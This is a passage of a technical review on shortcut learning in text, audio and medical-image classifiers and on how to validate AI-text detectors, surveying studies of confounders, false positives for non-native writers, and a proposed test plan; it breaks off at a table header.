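The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue is to change the cue and leave the target signal alone. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) recommends such controlled changes for systems that detect fake voices. The experiments with surgical ink and pasted source tags used this method. Its conclusions hold only if the edit changes nothing else that matters, and it can test only cues that someone has thought of.

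*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. After removing duplicates, faulty programs and patterns with little connection to a label, the researchers keep the ten strongest. A language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, the researchers count the pattern as one the classifier relies on.

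They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, which they had trained to compare two sentences. The tests confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For example, removing shared words lowered the probability of "follows" by an average of 15 percentage points. RoBERTa's output hardly changed for three of the patterns that BERT relied on, although both models, like the two horse classifiers, had learned from the same data.

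The tenth pattern was "always" or a similar word in the first sentence and "never" or a similar word in the second. The odds of a contradiction were 10 times as high when it was present, the strongest link of any pattern, but it failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as further evidence that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a strongly linked pattern. But removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the confirmed patterns. Because it occurred in only 1% of contradictions, the test may have had too few examples to confirm a real effect.

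In two collections of film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "stupid" strongly predicted the label. But when the rewriting removed such words and kept the opinion, BERT's predicted probability changed by less than one percentage point on average. BERT had evidently learned to recognise the opinion in other wording too. These results come from a single training run.

In a check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label. Even so, rewriting a sentence can change its style or length along with the pattern. When several patterns occurred together, the edits usually removed them all, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. The method also cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style, because no short true-or-false program can express them.

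### Naming shortcuts in sound

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) turns explanations of individual recordings into a list of words that a person can check. The method divides each recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silences different combinations, and estimates which pieces matter most to the classifier. It keeps the top 10% and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and another language model extracts recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 recordings. A concept goes on the list if at least three of the six models support it.

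To test the method, the researchers trained some classifiers on recordings where the target sound always came with a companion sound, and others on recordings without the companion sound. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Target and companion | Trained with companion: tested with / without it | Trained without companion: tested with / without it | Concept found for the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
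| Applause, laughter | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.90 | laughter |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.86 | none |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.76 | continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.81 | male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.83 | speaking |

The researchers counted a shortcut as learned when removing the companion significantly lowered the score, which happened in every pair except dog and clock. The classifiers trained without the companion help check whether the recordings without it were harder anyway. For liquid sounds, such a classifier did equally well on both test sets, so the recordings without speech were not harder. For birds, it did better on the windy recordings, so the shortcut may not explain all of the fall from 0.89 to 0.71.

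The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts but labelled the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". Every companion sound it identified was one the classifier had learned to use. But its lists contained unexpected entries, such as "explosion" and "beep" for applause, and a person would have to listen to the recordings to find out what these meant. Five pairs are too few to estimate how often the method would fail. A cue that runs through a whole recording, such as microphone hiss, would probably be harder to find because every short piece contains the same amount of it.

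### Why encoding an attribute is not the same as using it

As with hospital signatures, a network can encode a patient's sex in its internal numbers without using it for the diagnosis. Suppose one internal number, h₁, measures a lung shadow and another, h₂, records the patient's sex:

disease score = 2 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

Anyone with access to h₂ could predict the patient's sex perfectly, yet changing h₂ would never change the disease score.

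Achara and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They trained two networks to detect pleural effusion on X-rays, one on data in which the patient's sex almost always matched the diagnosis and the other on balanced data. A simple classifier could predict sex almost equally well from the internal numbers of both, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.91. Yet the balanced network was substantially more accurate on its worst group than the other network was on its own worst group.

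Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, vary how strongly a network encodes a patient's age and see what else changes. The network has shared layers and two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. During training, they multiply the signal that the age output sends back to the shared layers by a factor. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age in these layers, and a negative factor weakens it.

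The researchers trained 125 such networks to detect pleural effusion. For each one, they measured the error in predicting age from the shared layers and how much the error rates in detecting the disease varied with age. A lower error in predicting age means that the network encodes age more strongly. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode it more strongly should have disease error rates that vary more with age. A correlation of −1 between the two measures would mean that this variation always increased as the error in predicting age fell.

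| Training data | Difference in mean age between patients with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | approximately none | 0.12, not significant |

The method detected a strong shortcut where the researchers had strengthened the link and none where they had removed it. How well a network encoded age would have been a poor guide to whether it used age as a shortcut. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, the error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

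Brown and colleagues also tested a skin classifier. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and its errors varied with age. The correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant, so they concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of this variation. This is weak evidence against a shortcut, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they treated as evidence of one in the original X-ray data.

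The method also does not measure the size of the shortcuts it detects, and it requires records of the attribute. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as a use of the attribute that makes errors more uneven across groups without considerably improving performance, so the test could miss a shortcut that harmed all age groups equally.

### Comparing regions across three networks

Achara and colleagues use attribution maps to find where in an image a classifier might be relying on an attribute such as sex. Their method, OSCAR, compares the network under test with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute. For each network, it divides the map of each image into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then removes from the other two rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict, and correlates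 the remainders. A high correlation means that the same regions tend to be important to the outputs of the tested network and the attribute predictor, beyond what the balanced network would explain.

When 50 of 10,000 training images were exceptions to the link between sex and label, the correlation was 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.85 to 0.97 for a hair-colour task using photographs of faces. As the researchers added more exceptions, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. They suggest that cues to sex are spread widely across an X-ray, partly because of the shadow of breast tissue, but concentrated in particular parts of a face.

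An intervention supports the second half of this explanation. When the researchers reduced the influence of the suspected regions in one of the face networks, accuracy in its worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. With the regions shuffled, accuracy was only 21.1%. On X-rays, the same correction raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% and slightly lowered another's. Diffuse cues are therefore still difficult to correct, even with a method that does not depend on people seeing them.

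The correlation does not prove reliance. Two networks can use different cues in the same region, and the balanced network may have shortcuts of its own. The method also requires records of the attribute and images aligned well enough that regions are comparable across them.

### What each test can rule out

These tests are better at exposing a particular shortcut than at ruling out shortcuts altogether, because each covers only certain cues or sites. They are most informative when used together. For example, a baseline can show that a cue is strong enough to explain a score, and editing that cue can then show whether the classifier relies on it.

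| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The score holds at a new site | Heavy reliance on cues whose link to the label breaks there | Cues that recur, such as signs of treatment |
| The score falls below that of another classifier tested at the same site | Patients or labels as the whole explanation for the fall | Which cue the first classifier used |
| A map highlights the lungs | Very little without further tests | Contrast, sharpness or another cue in the same place |
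| A capable source-only baseline scores about 0.5 | The tested cue as the explanation for a high score | Cues the baseline cannot detect |
| A source-only baseline matches the classifier | The score as evidence of using the target signal | Whether the classifier uses that source cue |
| Editing one feature leaves the output unchanged | Strong reliance on that feature in the tested examples | Other features and other kinds of example |
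| Editing one feature changes the output, and nothing else has changed | The claim that the classifier ignores that feature | Whether the feature's link to the label will hold in use |

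## What AI-text detectors learn besides authorship

An AI-text detector is a classifier that labels a text as written by a person or by a language model. Its developers have to collect examples of both kinds, so they can make the same mistakes as the people who assembled datasets of X-rays and cough recordings. A PCR test could also establish whether a patient had COVID-19 independently of the X-ray, but no comparable test can establish whether a person or a model wrote a finished paragraph.

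### How detectors work

One common method measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give every possible next token a probability. When a model writes, it mostly picks tokens that it considers likely, so another model should find its text easier to predict than a person's. For a text of N tokens, the usual measures are

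entropy = −(1/N) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token N | all earlier tokens)]

perplexity = e^entropy

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity is below a cut-off. GLTR refines this approach by using each token's rank among the model's guesses, and Binoculars does so by comparing the results from two models.

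These methods need no training on labelled texts, but someone has to choose a cut-off, and one that works well for one kind of text can work badly for another. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports the average entropy of several kinds of Czech text, measured with a small language model.

| Czech texts | Written by people | Written by language models |
|---|---|---|
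| National corpus, mostly news and magazines | 3.30 | 2.14 |
| Online news | 2.82 | 1.89 |
| Wikipedia | 2.40 | 1.67 |
| Thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT | 2.34 | not tested |

Within each kind of text, the machine-written examples were more predictable. Suppose a detector flags any text with entropy below 2.72, halfway between the two averages for the national corpus. If the entropies are normally distributed with the reported spreads, it would catch 98% of the machine-written texts in that corpus and wrongly flag 2% of the human-written ones. It would also flag about 85% of the thesis abstracts, all of which were written before ChatGPT existed.

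The other common method is to train a classifier on labelled human and machine texts. Many developers start from a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa and train it further on these texts. Others calculate features such as sentence length and give them to a simpler classifier. Either kind of classifier can use any difference between the two classes in the training data.

### What the target signal could be

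Kirichenko (2026) argues in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* that a text's origin is a fact about how it was written, and that a reader sees only the result. A person and a model can both write "Thank you for your letter", and a reader could not tell from those five words which of them wrote it. Longer texts contain more evidence because a model's habits of wording and grammar add up.

The target signal can therefore only be the traces that machine generation leaves in the wording, whatever the topic or source. But other causes can leave similar traces. Kirichenko points to strict assignments, editorial rules and website templates, which make human writing more uniform. Different generators may also leave different traces. A watermark, a statistical pattern deliberately built into a generator's text, would be a clearer signal, but only for generators that have one.

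Kirichenko tested how far existing measures depend on the conditions of writing. Four generators produced Russian texts for 45 tasks, with instructions that ranged from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical features of machine text. All the texts compared were machine-generated, so a measure of origin alone would not have changed with the instructions. Three of the four measures in the study gave lower scores and the fourth, a language model acting as judge, gave higher ones, so the measures evidently did not all respond to the same property.

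### How confounders enter the data

Several ordinary decisions about collecting texts can tie a confounder to the label.

| Confounder | How it becomes linked to the label |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Developers take human texts from websites or archives and generate the machine texts themselves |
| Topic and genre | The human texts are stories, for example, and the machine texts are mostly essays |
| Length | The generators write shorter or longer texts than the people did |
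| Formatting | Human texts keep a publisher's layout, while generators use their own paragraphs and headings |
| Prompt | Developers give the generators only a few different instructions |
| Generator | The machine texts come from a few models |
| Date | Developers choose human texts from before ChatGPT, to be sure of the label, and generate the machine texts later |
| First language | Most of the human examples come from fluent writers |

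Kirichenko's own collection confounds source with authorship. A baseline given only the name of each text's source had a median AUC of 1.0, as with worst-case confounding in the early COVID-19 collections. The comparison between sets of instructions avoids this problem because it uses only machine texts.

Formatting that readers would not notice can affect a detector's accuracy. Al Ali and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-type detector on the Czech corpus and tested it on essays by Czech schoolchildren. It correctly labelled 71.6% of them as human. The essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but stop a line from breaking. Changing only these to ordinary spaces reduced accuracy to 42.4%. The training data contained no non-breaking spaces, so searching it for them would not have revealed the problem. The researchers suspect that the detector had learned a broader rule,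 that rare tokens indicate a human writer.

Developers can remove several confounders at once by matching human and machine texts. For the detector MELD, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite passages from scientific papers written before 2021. Each rewrite kept the topic, the equations and roughly the length of its original, so none of these could reveal the label. The originals and rewrites also covered subject matter from the same period. This matching does not remove patterns specific to the models and prompts that produced the rewrites.

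### Thirty features on two benchmarks

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, examined what classifiers learn from two standard collections, PAN CLEF and COLING. They calculated 38 linguistic features for each text, such as the number of paragraphs, the variety of vocabulary and the share of pronouns. They selected the 30 most useful features for each collection and trained four standard kinds of classifier.

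The human texts in PAN CLEF come largely from fiction, including old books from Project Gutenberg, and from writers whom researchers had asked to disguise their style. COLING contains ordinary informational writing from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. The researchers report F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written:

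F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + wrongly flagged + missed)

The best F1 was 0.9734 on PAN CLEF and 0.8025 on COLING. The table also shows results for detectors trained on one collection and tested on the other. The last row shows the score of a rule that labels every text as machine-written, calculated from the numbers of human and machine texts.

| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to PAN | COLING to COLING |
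|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| XGBoost | 0.969 | 0.672 | 0.786 | 0.785 |
| Random forest | 0.958 | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| Logistic regression | 0.955 | 0.765 | 0.828 | 0.755 |
| Flagging every text | 0.784 | 0.772 | 0.784 | 0.772 |

Classifiers trained on PAN scored much lower on COLING than on PAN, but so did classifiers trained on COLING. The support vector machine trained on PAN scored 0.973 on PAN and 0.766 on COLING. Training it on COLING instead raised its COLING score only to 0.768, so most of the drop is because COLING is harder for these features.

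Flagging every text as machine-written earns a high F1 because most of the texts are machine-written and F1 doesn't count human texts correctly left unflagged. A high F1 can therefore hide many false positives. On 10,000 COLING texts, the researchers' best COLING classifier caught 6,141 of 6,280 machine texts but also flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, a false-positive rate of 74%. Calculated from these yes-or-no answers, its AUC is only 0.62. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may have helped classifiers trained on it to transfer to PAN. But those classifiers scored 0.78 to 0.83 on PAN, where flagging everything scores 0.784, so there is little evidence of useful transfer.

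They also tested the best classifier from each collection on texts from three generators released after both collections were complete.

| Generator | Texts | Missed by the PAN classifier | Missed by the COLING classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The test included no human texts, so a low miss rate may only mean that a classifier flags nearly everything, as the COLING classifier tends to do. The reversal between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is more informative, because it shows that which generator was harder to detect depended on the training data.

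Attribution scores were highest for different features in the two collections. The variety of parts of speech mattered most in PAN, while the number of paragraphs and how far a standard program could compress the text mattered most in COLING. Among the 10,000 COLING texts, correctly flagged machine texts had a median of one paragraph and correctly cleared human texts had 17. Wrongly flagged human texts also had a median of one. Pasting an essay into a form that strips its line breaks could therefore raise its score. Length mattered too, since wrongly flagged human texts averaged 221 words and correctly cleared ones averaged 421.

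Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned patterns of the datasets rather than machine authorship. The paragraph counts support this, but the averages for variety of parts of speech, about 2 in PAN and 12 in COLING, complicate it. The paper defines this feature as the entropy of the part-of-speech labels. A value of 12 would require at least 4,096 labels, but English grammar software uses a few dozen. The researchers apparently calculated the feature differently for the two collections, which could itself have prevented some transfer between them.

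The other complication comes from a test on Ghostbuster, a third collection, where the best single PAN classifier had an average F1 of 0.64 but combining all four raised it to 0.946. For COLING, the combination raised the score from 0.786 to 0.871. Two-thirds of the Ghostbuster texts are machine-written, so flagging everything would score 0.80. The combined PAN classifiers' high score would be hard to explain if the features had captured only peculiarities of PAN.

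### Changing the prompt, the generator or the subject

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, separated some of these influences. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four sources: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven language models, prompted in six styles, wrote a counterpart to each text on the same topic and with the same target length. The researchers removed obvious giveaways, such as bullet points and openers like "Certainly!", and trained a separate detector for each combination of source, model and prompt style.

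Accuracy was almost perfect when the test texts came from the same combination as the training texts. Changing the prompt usually had little effect, but average accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% with a prompt that showed the model three human examples. Detectors trained on texts from the Qwen or Solar models did poorly on texts from Llama. Accuracy fell most when the subject changed. Detectors trained on abstracts classified as few as 57% of news texts correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

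The researchers had matched the texts for topic and length, so neither can explain the near-perfect scores. Even when trained on carefully matched data, detectors can evidently learn a difference that holds among abstracts but not among news articles. That difference may be a real effect of machine writing, but only in a particular genre.

To look for causes, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features and calculated how the gap between human and machine texts changed from training to test:

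shift = (human average − machine average in training) − (human average − machine average in test)

They then correlated these shifts with accuracy. The strongest overall correlation was 0.416, between past-tense verbs and the accuracy of detectors built on DeBERTa, another pretrained language model, when the generator changed. This feature therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. For detectors built on RoBERTa, the strongest correlation was with the pronoun "it". Some individual settings had correlations above 0.7, such as the one for the share of short sentences in reviews by Llama, but the researchers had selected the strongest of 80 features in each setting. When the subject changed, no feature remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

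Such features may play a larger role than the weak correlations suggest, because exchanging the training and test sets reverses the sign of the shift. If a change in verb tense reduces accuracy equally in both directions, the two cases cancel, and the correlation is zero even though tense caused both losses.

Prompts may have influenced earlier detectors more because developers used so few of them to generate training text. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection*, studied a RoBERTa detector trained mostly on ChatGPT's answers to plain questions. When they changed ChatGPT's instructions, the detector's AUC on one set of questions fell from 0.98 to 0.62. They had searched for instructions that would mislead this detector, so the fall is larger than an ordinary change of prompt would cause. In the same test,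 the AUC of a simple perplexity score fell further, from 0.97 to 0.56, although it had not been trained on those prompts, so a learned shortcut cannot be the whole explanation.

The retraining experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained the detector further on 2,000 questions, each with a human answer and two machine answers, one to the plain prompt and one to a different prompt. Its AUC rose in all 36 test settings, in one case from 0.39 to 0.99. Detectors retrained on machine answers to only one of the prompts remained weaker on answers to the other, so the variety of prompts mattered. The gains were smallest for texts that another language model had reworded, which suggests that varying the prompts does not make up for using a single generator.

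### Non-native writers: the 2023 result

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they wrongly flag people writing in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest.

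Besides first language, the two groups of writers differed in age and assignment. Their essays also came from different sources, the TOEFL essays from a Chinese education forum and the American ones from a competition on automatic essay scoring. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested the detectors on altered versions of the essays. The share of TOEFL essays flagged fell to 11.8% when ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and the share of American essays flagged rose from about 5% to 56.7% when ChatGPT simplified them. Word choice clearly affected the detectors. But ChatGPT had rewritten all these texts, so the 56.7% is not a false-positive rate in the usual sense, and the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often even though a machine had edited them.

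### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a current commercial detector, on the same English essays. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is far below the earlier 61.3% and lower than the best detector's 48% in 2023, but the gap between the groups remained. Plagramme's scores on these essays had almost no correlation with entropy, so the original explanation no longer seems to fit.

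The same researchers found no consistent disadvantage for non-native writers of Czech. Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 essays by learners and 1 of 100 by native-speaking children. The learners' essays were less predictable, with an average entropy of 3.48 against 3.19. A limited vocabulary makes a text easier to predict, but mistakes make it harder, and there are many ways to make mistakes in Czech grammar. The bias found in English may therefore not apply to other languages.

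Detectors also perform better on professional writing. In a study of letters to a dermatology journal, they classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human (Du and Koga, 2025, *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*). The letters came from three Asian countries and the United States (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025, *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*). Du and Koga object that many authors at American institutions grew up speaking another language, so the study may understate any difference between native and non-native writers. Their objection does not affect the finding that few human letters overall were flagged as AI.

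Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, have also done well on texts from before ChatGPT. Neither flagged any of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), and both had very low false-positive rates on older university application essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). These rates are averages over all writers, so they can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. If one writer in 20 belongs to a group with a false-positive rate of 10%, and the detector never flags anyone else by mistake, the overall rate is 0.5%.

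The largest test used only non-native writing. For *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 documents from an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. Each document included the author's draft and a native-speaking editor's corrected version. The researchers ran 13 freely available detectors on both versions, without adjusting the detectors to this material. The table shows some of the false-positive rates for documents from 2018 to 2022.

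| Detector | Author's draft | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank, a simple predictability score | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The extreme figures are weak evidence about the writers. The researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cut-off, although some of the predictability scores were never designed for this. A detector that flags every document has an unsuitable cut-off, whoever wrote the documents. Binoculars' rate of 0.0% also doesn't show that it works, because the test included no machine texts.

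Comparing drafts with their edited versions is more useful because the author and content stayed the same. Editing made MAGE flag fewer documents and Fast-DetectGPT flag more, so polished English does not affect all detectors the same way. The amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in score changes. The study shows that style affects detector scores even when the author is the same, but it included no drafts by native writers, so it could not measure a gap between native and non-native writers.

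The detector company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper describes the evidence that detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for a machine's as anecdotal. *Who Writes What* (2025) found that characteristics of the author influence detectors' results, but it relied mainly on freely available detectors and essays by Asian learners of English. *BAID* (2025) extends such tests to age, dialect, formality and political leaning, among other things.

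### Three explanations of failure

A detector may fail for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy: it learned a shortcut, newer generators no longer produce the features it relies on, or some people's writing has those same features.

The paragraph count in COLING is a likely shortcut, because it distinguishes human from machine text in that collection but can change without any change in authorship or wording. Developers can test such a cue by editing only that cue, as Al Ali and colleagues did with the non-breaking spaces. They can remove the shortcut by collecting human and machine texts that do not differ in the cue, or by standardising it before training.

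If a detector's signal weakens when only the generator changes, the detector should miss more machine texts. Li and colleagues may have found a case of this. GLTR had an AUC of 0.995 on a collection of early ChatGPT answers, but 0.42 on texts from four recent models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Binoculars fell from 0.79 to 0.45. Because both detectors fell below 0.5, they rated a recent machine text as more human than a human text slightly more often than not.

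Neither GLTR nor Binoculars was trained on labelled texts, so neither could have learned a shortcut from them. But the two collections also covered different subjects, and GLTR had scored only 0.64 on another older collection, so newer generators may not account for the whole fall in scores. A better test would use the same prompts for an old and a new generator and compare their outputs with the same human texts.

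Using another method, MELD still detected 99.7% of the recent texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, without any training on that collection. It also detected 98% of texts from two DeepSeek models at the same false-positive rate, although its training data included no texts from that family. It performed less well on one older collection, where its AUC was only 0.78. Changing the human examples would not restore a weakened signal, but developers can retrain on newer generators or look for another signal.

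When some people's writing shares a signal with machine text, detectors that rely on that signal mainly err by raising false alarms. Al Ali and colleagues measured an average entropy of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones. If the values follow bell curves with the reported spreads, a detector that flags everything below 2.4 would flag about 40% of the TOEFL essays and 9% of the American ones. Low entropy can be a real effect of machine generation even if it also has other causes. It is then imperfect evidence rather than a shortcut, like the lung shadow that a second illness can also cause. With a lower cut-off, the detector would flag fewer TOEFL essays but miss more machine texts. Developers can instead look for features that separate machine texts from those of language learners, which requires learners' texts in the training data.

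Plagramme's 23.1% is harder to classify. Since its scores did not follow entropy, it may rely on another feature common to learners' writing and machine text, or on something peculiar to essays from one Chinese forum. Comparing native and non-native writers who answered the same question under the same conditions would help distinguish these possibilities.

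## How to validate an AI-text detector

Researchers could not tell whether the early COVID-19 classifiers recognised the disease, because disease and source coincided in the collected images. The same doubt applies to an AI-text detector if four premises are true of it:

1. Its human and machine texts come from different sources.
2. Traces of those sources predict the label.
3. Training makes the detector use those traces.
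4. The test texts contain the same traces.

If the premises are true, a high test score does not establish that the detector detects machine authorship. But they are claims about a particular detector and its data, and each faces a serious objection.

### Objections to the premises

Human and machine texts differ much less in source if a language model writes a counterpart to every human text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used this design to audit four detectors. They started with 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. Four language models then wrote a passage of similar content and length for each one. The human news articles averaged 460 words, and the models' versions averaged 431 to 458.

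Such mirroring controls only for the features the researchers thought to match. About half of the human passages came from old novels, and some of these had no full stops. A readability formula based partly on sentence length gave the human passages an average school grade of 45, against 8 to 10 for the machine versions. A classifier that only looked for missing full stops would have recognised some of the human passages.

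In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) removed a typographical confound before training their own detectors. They had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT. The archived abstracts had straight quotation marks and plain characters for subscripts, while the models used curly quotation marks and real subscripts. The researchers converted everything to the plain forms, which changed 46% of the rewrites but only 17% of the human abstracts. Without this step, typography would have helped the detectors distinguish the rewrites from the human abstracts.

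Traces of a text's source also predict the label less well when each class comes from many sources. Companies that sell detectors can collect far more varied texts than the academic benchmarks contain, but their training data are private, so outsiders cannot measure how well the source alone predicts the label in those data.

Training also doesn't always make a classifier use an available cue, as the two horse classifiers showed. Developers can look for human texts that their detector wrongly flags and add them to the training data, which is called hard-negative mining. Each added text is an exception that makes a shortcut less useful. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the company behind the detector Pangram credits this method for the detector's low false-positive rate. A detector may therefore not rely on shortcuts even when they are available. But if source traces alone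 could have produced its test score, nobody can tell from the score whether the detector used them.

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from independent audits, which use texts the detector's developers did not choose. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The table shows the share of human texts that each detector wrongly flagged in this study and three others.

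| Human texts | Number | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, six genres, cut-off of 0.5 | 1,992 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI, well-known authors | 495 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, abstracts from 2013–2015 | 306 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, PNAS abstracts | 5,000 | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |

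A detector that treats some common feature of human collections as a sign of AI would be unlikely to produce these rates. The result does not extend to all detectors, since an older one based on RoBERTa flagged 95% of Jabarian and Imas's human passages at the same cut-off. The companies may also have trained their detectors on some of these texts, most of which were public.

Private essays avoid that last problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2025, each with five essays. In the three application rounds before ChatGPT could have had much influence, GPTZero classified almost no essays as AI-written with high confidence. The researchers found no sign that the rate was higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. This is better evidence than a benchmark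 score because the essays come from the kind of people the programme would be checking.

A detector that labelled every text as human would pass all these tests, so detectors also need to be tested on machine-written text. When Nakajima and Mizuno gave Pangram 400 abstracts rewritten by each model version, it labelled 6.5% of those by GPT-5 as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta.

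An admissions office needs reliable predictions and may not care which features produce them. Ignoring the features is reasonable for false positives, as long as the applicants and the questions stay much the same. It is harder to justify for missed machine texts, because the generators keep changing. The argument from medical imaging is therefore a strong reason to doubt detectors supported only by a benchmark score, but a much weaker reason to expect the leading commercial detectors to flag ordinary human prose.

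### A test plan

Each step below guards against a particular way in which a test can mislead.

1. State what the detector is for and what counts as AI-written. Otherwise, people can count the same flag as a success or an error.
2. Match the human and machine texts on topic, length, format and period, so that none of these gives away the label.
3. Run a source-only baseline on the finished collection, such as a classifier that receives only the layout, the punctuation and the date. A score well above chance means that the matching missed something, as it did for some variables in the British cough study.
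4. Keep whole corpora, generators and prompts out of the training data. A random split puts all of them on both sides and hides any dependence on them.
5. Use human texts from before language models, whose labels are certain, and recent ones, because people's writing changes.
6. Report errors separately for each group of writers and kind of text. A low average can conceal a high rate in a small group.
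7. Fix the cut-off before the test. A cut-off chosen to suit the test texts makes the detector look better than it will be in use.
8. Repeat the test when a new generator appears or the company updates the detector.

Attribution maps cannot replace these steps, since a word may stand out either for its topic or for who wrote it. Deliberate evasion needs a separate test, because people can alter machine-written text so that detectors miss it.

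The choice of prompts in step 4 can greatly affect the measured detection rate. In Epoch AI's audit, all three detectors caught at least 99% of the passages that models wrote from a short, plain prompt. They missed 10% to 18% when the prompt included five passages by an author and asked for the same style. A test with only plain prompts would have made the detectors look nearly perfect.

### Light editing and the meaning of an error

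Suppose a detector reports that an essay is "98% AI-generated". In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) asks whether this is the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks machine-written. He also distinguishes three tasks: classifying a text as machine-like, identifying the process that produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi ask whether a human text with minimal AI polishing should count as AI-generated.

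For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, published in August 2026, researchers at the University of Notre Dame collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. In one condition, they had the language model Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract without seeing the article, and in another they had it write a new abstract from the article alone. The table shows the share of each set of abstracts that the detectors flagged at a cut-off of 0.5.

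| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
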